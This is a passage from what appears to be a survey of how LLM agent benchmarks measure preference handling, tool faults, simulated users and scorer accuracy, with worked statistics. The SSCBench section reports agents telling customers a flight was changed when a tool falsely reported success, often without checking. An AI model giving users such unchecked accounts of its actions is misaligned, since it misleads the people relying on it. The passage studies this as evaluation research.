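The share of plans that were both sound and respectful of the user's preferences fell from 31.86% to 7.02%. Soundness fell even further than respect for preferences, so the drop doesn't prove that agents forget what the user wants once tool results start to arrive. They were at least as likely to spoil the plan in other ways.

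More importantly, success is defined differently in the two columns. The first covers one plan, while in the second a run succeeds only if every update in it passes. If a run has k updates and each passes independently with probability p, all of them pass with probability pᵏ. The next table shows the value of p at which 7.02% of runs would succeed.

| Updates in the run | Success rate of a single update |
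|---|---|
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 77% |

When a run has three or more updates, a single update could be better than the average first plan and the overall score would still fall to 7%. An error in one update tends to carry over to the next, so updates are not independent and the true rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table. A fairer comparison would report how often the first update passes, or the average pass rate over all updates.

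This difference in standards may also explain why some models' rates hardly fell. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 24.0% to 21.7%, while Grok 4.5 went from 59.6% to 0.7%. A model that makes fewer tool calls writes fewer updates and has fewer chances to fail. The models may also not have been tested on the same tasks. Most of the published rates match whole numbers of tasks out of 146, the number labelled hard, but the rates for two models match whole numbers out of all 214.

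Agents did much better at putting preferences into individual tool calls. On average, they did this correctly in 77.5% of runs, even though a single wrong call fails the run. Lai and colleagues see this as a gap between carrying out single steps and planning. Preferences may also be easier to apply when a tool has a field for them, such as the star rating in a hotel search, and the researchers designed the tools to include such fields.

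*PDEU-Bench* doesn't separate the effect of a faulty tool from that of an ordinary result. An update may follow either a time-out or a successful search that returns what the agent expected. To find out whether faults make agents lose track of preferences, the researchers would have to repeat the runs with and without faults.

### One interface change, two users

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm from a tool change depends on what the agent has stored about its user. The comparisons so far treat that harm as the same for every user.

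They compare two users of an assistant that writes reports. The assistant relies on a statistics service, which used to accept two lists of numbers and return their correlation. After an update, the service also requires the name of the method. One is a light user, for whom the assistant has no saved procedures. When its first call fails, the assistant reads the error, adds the missing argument and carries on.

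For a heavy user, the assistant has saved a note about the old call and a procedure that produces the weekly report. The same update breaks a task that used to work. Trying to fix it can make things worse if the assistant fills the gaps with other outdated assumptions, such as an old rule about how long to keep personal data. The researchers describe a case where bad repairs spread errors into report tables and later checks.

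They write the quality of an agent's adaptation as

Q(A, e | u),

where A is the agent, e is the change and u is everything the agent has stored for this user. A test with a single generic user gives one value of Q and can't show how much it varies.

One of the measures they propose is the *regression rate*, the share of tasks that the agent used to solve for a user and no longer solves after the change:

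ρ = tasks solved before but not after / tasks solved before.

Suppose an update breaks 1 of the 10 tasks the agent could do for the light user and 12 of the 40 it could do for the heavy user. The regression rates are 10% and 30%. Pooling the tasks gives 26%, which doesn't match either user's rate.

Qian and colleagues support this argument with worked examples and present it as a design for future tests. They don't measure how large the difference between users is in practice. But *Experience Rot* makes the difference plausible, because a heavy user's assistant is in the same position as the agents in that paper that relied on outdated experience.

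More information about the user may not always help. An assistant's memory may contain both a preference ("weekly report, with correlations") and a method of satisfying it (the old call). The update invalidates only the method. Clearing the memory would remove the error but also the preference, so storing the two separately would probably help.

The researchers checked whether 15 public evaluation procedures could detect such differences. None met all four of their conditions: an explicit change, an agent that keeps its memory across the change, a measure of the effect on other parts of the agent, and variation between users. They describe the audit as narrow, and another reader might define the conditions more loosely.

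### The missing combination

None of the four papers discussed above reports results for all four combinations of known or hidden preferences with reliable or faulty tools, so none can measure how the two problems interact.

*AgentNoiseBench* comes closest, because it reports scores for each benchmark with no noise, with user noise and with tool noise. VitaBench and τ²-bench both allow the two kinds of noise in the same run, but Wang and colleagues leave that combination to future work. Their averages allow a rough estimate of the missing average score. If the losses added up, it would be 34.6% on τ²-bench and 23.9% on VitaBench. If each kind of noise removed the same share of successes as it does alone, it would be 37.1% and 25.7%. A score well below these ranges would mean that the two problems make each other worse. The experiment would still test noisy users in general rather than uncertainty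 about preferences, because only some of the user noise leaves out information.

Some earlier tests partly answer this question. In *UserBench*, the agent has to discover the user's preferences while every fifth search fails, but there are no runs with only one of these problems. *ToolRobustBench* combines incomplete requests with unstable tools, but its tasks need only one tool call, so a fault has little chance to disrupt a conversation about what the user wants.

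In longer tasks, tool failures and uncertainty about the user's preferences can affect each other, sometimes helpfully. A failed search can stop the user from discovering what they want, and an agent can mistake a tool's error for a problem with the user's request, as in *DRIFT-BENCH*. But a visible obstacle can also prompt the agent to consult the user, as the unavailable favourites did in *iPrefBench*, and the user's answer could reveal other things the agent didn't know.

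Knowing the user can also help an agent notice a faulty tool. If an agent knows that a traveller takes the same nonstop flight every month, it has reason to doubt a search that finds only flights with layovers. An agent without that knowledge would probably accept the result. If knowing the user helps in this way, giving the agent the user's preferences would recover more of the lost performance when tools return wrong results than when they work.

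A test of these possibilities would have to control which tool fails and when. If a search tool fails before the user has seen any options, the user can't react to them, and a preference can stay hidden. This can't happen when a booking tool fails after the user has chosen. Random faults would mix the two cases, and the average could show no interaction because strong interactions in opposite directions cancelled out.

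## How far can these measurements be trusted?

Most of the tests so far rely on a simulated user, an injected fault or a scorer, and many rely on all three. An error in any of these can make it look as if the agent failed to learn a preference, handle a fault or carry out a task when it did nothing wrong. Random errors mostly add noise, but systematic errors can make the wrong cause of failure look like the main one.

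### Do simulated users behave like people?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people in the United States. Each participant received the simulator's usual instruction and played the customer in a chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2. They collected three conversations for each of the 165 retail and airline tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people, more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and up to 77.8% with the best ones.

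In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier but doesn't know the order number. The human participant typed fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273", failed an identity check and needed eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences, said when first asked that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

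When simulating a customer, GPT-4o also proposed a different approach, such as offering another email address, in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These counts come from keyword matching and cover all messages, not just those after an error. Still, the difference could distort tests of faulty tools, because a customer who offers another email address after a failed lookup has done part of the agent's recovery for it.

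Helpfulness may not explain the whole 14-point difference. If a participant forgets one of the requests in the instruction, the agent fails because the final database won't match the expected one. Real customers aren't given a script, so they can't cause this kind of failure. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants played their role badly, which probably removed some of the most confusing customers.

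A simulator that lowers the agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators trained on real conversations as lowering assistants' scores and exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the agent succeeded less often with the four models trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with real people, even though those models didn't behave much like people. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the four models scored between 47 and 67, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76. People scored 93 when compared with one another.

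Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Instructions to reveal information gradually, ask questions and show frustration reduced the share of GPT-5-mini's words in its first two messages from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But the model then expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Do the two studies of real users conflict?

*Lost in Simulation* reports a less uniform error. Its researchers ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many of the five runs succeeded, from none to all, and chose three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then took the customer's role in these 18 tasks, with the same agent.

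With US participants, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks that had a 0% success rate with simulated users, and 39.0% of those that had a 60% success rate. The researchers conclude that tests with simulated users underestimate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

The underestimate partly follows from how the tasks were chosen. At the lowest level, the simulated success rate is 0%, and success with people can't be lower than that, so the simulator can only match or underestimate it. Five failures also don't prove that the simulated success rate is zero, because an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task fails five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the difference remains. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only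 three tasks.

| | Larger study | Four-country study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Participants | 451, all in the US | About 40 in most age, dialect and country groups |
| Simulators compared with people | 31 | GPT-4o |
| Success with US participants | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50%, by design |

The two studies' results are compatible. The six difficulty levels in the four-country study are evenly spaced from 0% to 100%, so the simulated success rate averages 50%. The agent's success rate with US participants was about 5 percentage points lower, so simulation made the tasks easier on average in both studies. Most of the disagreement concerns the hardest tasks, where the choice of tasks exaggerates it.

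The average also hides differences between groups. The agent solved 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The *calibration error*, which is the average distance between human and simulated success across the six levels, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English, 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. A simulator that fits one group well can therefore mislead about how the agent would serve another.

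### What does a helpful simulator do to the oracle gap?

A simulator that volunteers preferences raises the hidden-preference score without changing the oracle score, so the gap between them looks too small.

Take the earlier example of an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs with known preferences and 50% with hidden ones. If the simulator gives them away in a share q of the hidden-preference runs, and the agent then does as well as if it had known them from the start,

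measured gap = (1 − q) × true gap.

With q = 0.4, the hidden-preference score rises to 62% and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. Even when the agent knows the preferences, other errors still make it fail in 20% of runs. A developer would therefore conclude that these errors cause more failures than not knowing the preferences, although the opposite is true.

General politeness has a less predictable effect. If a clear and patient customer helps the agent equally in both conditions, both scores rise and the gap stays the same. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare known and hidden preferences, so we can't use their 14 points to estimate how much simulators shrink the gap.

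Test designers use several methods to stop simulated users from leaking preferences that should stay hidden from the agent. The simulator in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) never receives the user's preferences, so it can't reveal them, but it can give only prepared answers to the agent's questions. Li and colleagues used rules to check each simulated message before sending it, then audited the messages after the experiments. They still found 21 leaks, all from two of their four simulated users. In 17 of these, the user asked the agent to check before sending a message to someone else, the kind of preference the test was meant to hide.

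A simulator can also be too reluctant, which makes the gap look too large. In a retail task, the simulator from *MIMESIS* (2026) kept refusing to identify itself and asked for a transfer, while the human customer questioned the request once and then complied. Strict rules can have the same effect. In the benchmark from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulator reveals a detail when the agent's question matches its keywords, and otherwise gives a reply such as "no particular preference". If the matching fails on a sensible question, the agent receives a false answer and may get the blame for acting on it. *ACCORD*'s simulator poses a similar risk when it deflects general questions about triggered preferences.

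### Could the agent have known that the tool was wrong?

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault test in which the agent tries to change a flight reservation and the tool replies "success", although the reservation stays the same. Two agents may both tell the customer that the flight has changed. One then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight, while the other never looks. An ordinary test would record the same fault and the same false claim for both.

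The measure compares T_E, the step at which the agent has seen enough evidence to contradict the false result, with T_S, the step at which it first uses the affected fact. The evidence came in time if T_E < T_S and too late if T_E > T_S. If it never came, T_E is infinite. Only runs with T_E < T_S can show that the agent relied on a false result despite having seen it contradicted.

The researchers built 120 cases in τ-bench's retail and airline environments, 30 for each of four faults. They included a case only if the agent had a normal way to expose the fault before using the false result. Five agents completed 1,191 runs with faults. The table covers each agent's first run on each case.

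| Fault | Runs | Evidence in time | Too late | Never | Agent relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date earlier than the outward flight | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Wrong type of payment method | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 59% |
| Wrong option for an ordered item | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 81%, excluding control runs |
| Tool reports a change it didn't make | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 72% |

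About a quarter of the runs, 135 of 531, failed the condition that evidence arrive in time. The proportion was much higher among the 101 runs in which agents relied on a false report of a change that had not been made. Evidence came in time in 17 of these runs, too late in 27 and never in 57. The 84 runs in which it came late or never are therefore not examples of agents ignoring evidence.

These agents differed mainly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna saw that it was unchanged in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. Training DeepSeek to weigh conflicting evidence wouldn't help much here, because it never obtained any.

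The design of the test also affects whether agents check. In a test by He and colleagues, removing a cue to read the reservation back cut the number of runs in which the agent did so from 61 to 18 out of 115. None of those 18 runs got the evidence in time, and reliance on the false report rose from 66% to 100%.

Readers who look only at the adoption rate will therefore overestimate how often agents disregard evidence and miss how often they fail to look for it. The bias is worse when agents have no way to discover the fault, as in the web-search test where every altered set of results lacked the true answer. The measured loss also depends on which noise the researchers choose. *AgentNoiseBench*, for example, searched for especially harmful noise.

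#### Can a program find the moment of error?

The automated judges that He and colleagues tested often couldn't sort these cases. They adapted AgentRx, the failure-diagnosis method from Barke and colleagues, and compared its results with the judgments of human reviewers. The adapted method found the exact step where the agent first relied on a false result in 45 of 88 runs. It also wrongly reported that the agent had relied on the result in 16 of 30 runs where it hadn't.

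The automated diagnosis recognised 93% of the runs where an agent relied on a false result after seeing evidence against it, but only 9% of those where the evidence never appeared in the log. Diagnosis of this kind would miss many silent tool faults and could attribute the resulting failures to something else. The judges in Kaynar and colleagues' fabrication study had an easier task because they could compare the final answer with the true one.

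Scoring only the end of a conversation can also overstate recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence that the change hadn't been made came too late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end, but it had already relied on it. The final message doesn't show whether the agent repaired any damage.

### How often is the scorer wrong?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

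| Benchmark | Scoring method | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | Database and text checks | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Checks of calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 30.5% |

In the 11 disputed verdicts on τ²-bench, the scorer rejected eight valid runs and passed three failed ones. In one valid run, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scorer required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations. (The paper lists this airline task under retail.) In one of the failed runs, the customer wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred them to a person without returning anything, and the scorer accepted the unchanged database.

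The audit warrants some caution because Vaghasiya and colleagues use it to introduce their own benchmark and tested only one agent on each of the others. Their benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' 95.5% of the time, and all 19 mismatches were valid runs that it rejected.

Exact text matching is especially prone to such rejections. Before finalizing *DetourBench* (2026), its developers audited 61 runs and found that their scorer had wrongly rejected 38 of them because it treated equivalent citation formats as different answers.

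#### How a strict scorer creates "execution errors"

Suppose the scorer rejects a share r of valid runs, whatever the agent knows about the user. If S is the true success rate,

measured success = (1 − r) × S,

measured failure = (1 − S) + r × S.

The next table applies this to the agent that truly succeeds in 80% of runs with known preferences and 50% with hidden ones. It also shows the opposite mistake, in which the scorer passes some failed runs.

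| Scorer | Preferences known | Preferences hidden | Oracle gap | Failures left when preferences are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 20% |
| Rejects 10% of valid runs | 72% | 45% | 27 points | 28% |
| Passes 10% of failed runs | 82% | 55% | 27 points | 18% |

Under the oracle baseline, where the agent knows the preferences, the strict scorer adds 8 percentage points of failure that look like the agent's mistakes. The problem grows as agents improve. If an agent truly succeeds 95% of the time with known preferences, the same scorer raises its failure rate from 5% to 14.5%, so about two thirds of the recorded failures are scoring errors. Scoring errors also make the oracle gap look smaller, whether the scorer rejects successful runs or accepts failed ones.

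Real scorers reject valid runs more often on some tasks than on others. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) judged that the tests for 55% of 2,001 coding tasks could reject a correct solution. In the original dataset, this was true of 74% of the tasks that a model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Unsolved tasks are therefore a poor sample of an agent's mistakes.

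About half of these faulty tests required behaviour that the task description didn't mention. After the researchers added the missing requirements, the model passed each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks didn't improve. In effect, the agent had been failing for not meeting a hidden preference, with no user to ask about it. An oracle that gave the agent a user's stated preferences wouldn't remove this kind of failure unless it also included the scorer's requirements.

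#### When the scorer passes almost everything

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a much larger error in the opposite direction in a study of 4,320 runs by four agents on τ-bench's retail tasks. τ-bench's scoring function determines the correct final database by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, then leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the first verdict. But Chen's software scored each run a second time, and that check compared the reference solution with itself.

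An agent that made no changes and just said goodbye could pass this database check. Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and found that 1,244 verdicts, or 29%, were false passes and none were false failures. Correcting the verdicts lowered the overall success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and individual agents' scores by 24 to 34 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third.

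Under the correct verdicts, 1,491 runs had failed, and the faulty scorer had passed 83% of them. If it did this equally often with known and hidden preferences, it would shrink a true oracle gap of 30 points to about 5. It would also hide nearly all the remaining execution errors. The missed failures would raise the score and could make the agent look more capable than it is.

An audit that examines only failed runs can't detect such an error. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 recorded failures and separates agent errors from broken tasks and mistaken rejections, but acknowledges that this can't estimate false passes. Checking a sample of successful runs as well would provide that estimate, and scoring each run twice would reveal a scorer that changes the database.

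#### Would the user agree with the verdict?

Zhou and colleagues asked their human participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the runs it had marked as passes. If both figures use the same definition of success, participants were no more likely to consider the agent successful in runs marked as passes than in those marked as failures.

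This doesn't mean the scorer is wrong in most failed runs. A customer may be satisfied with a refund that went to the wrong card, because only the database shows the mistake. A customer may also be unhappy with a correct refusal, and 81% of the runs that participants attributed to a policy restriction received a passing score. The participants were also role-playing, so they had no refund or flight of their own to lose.
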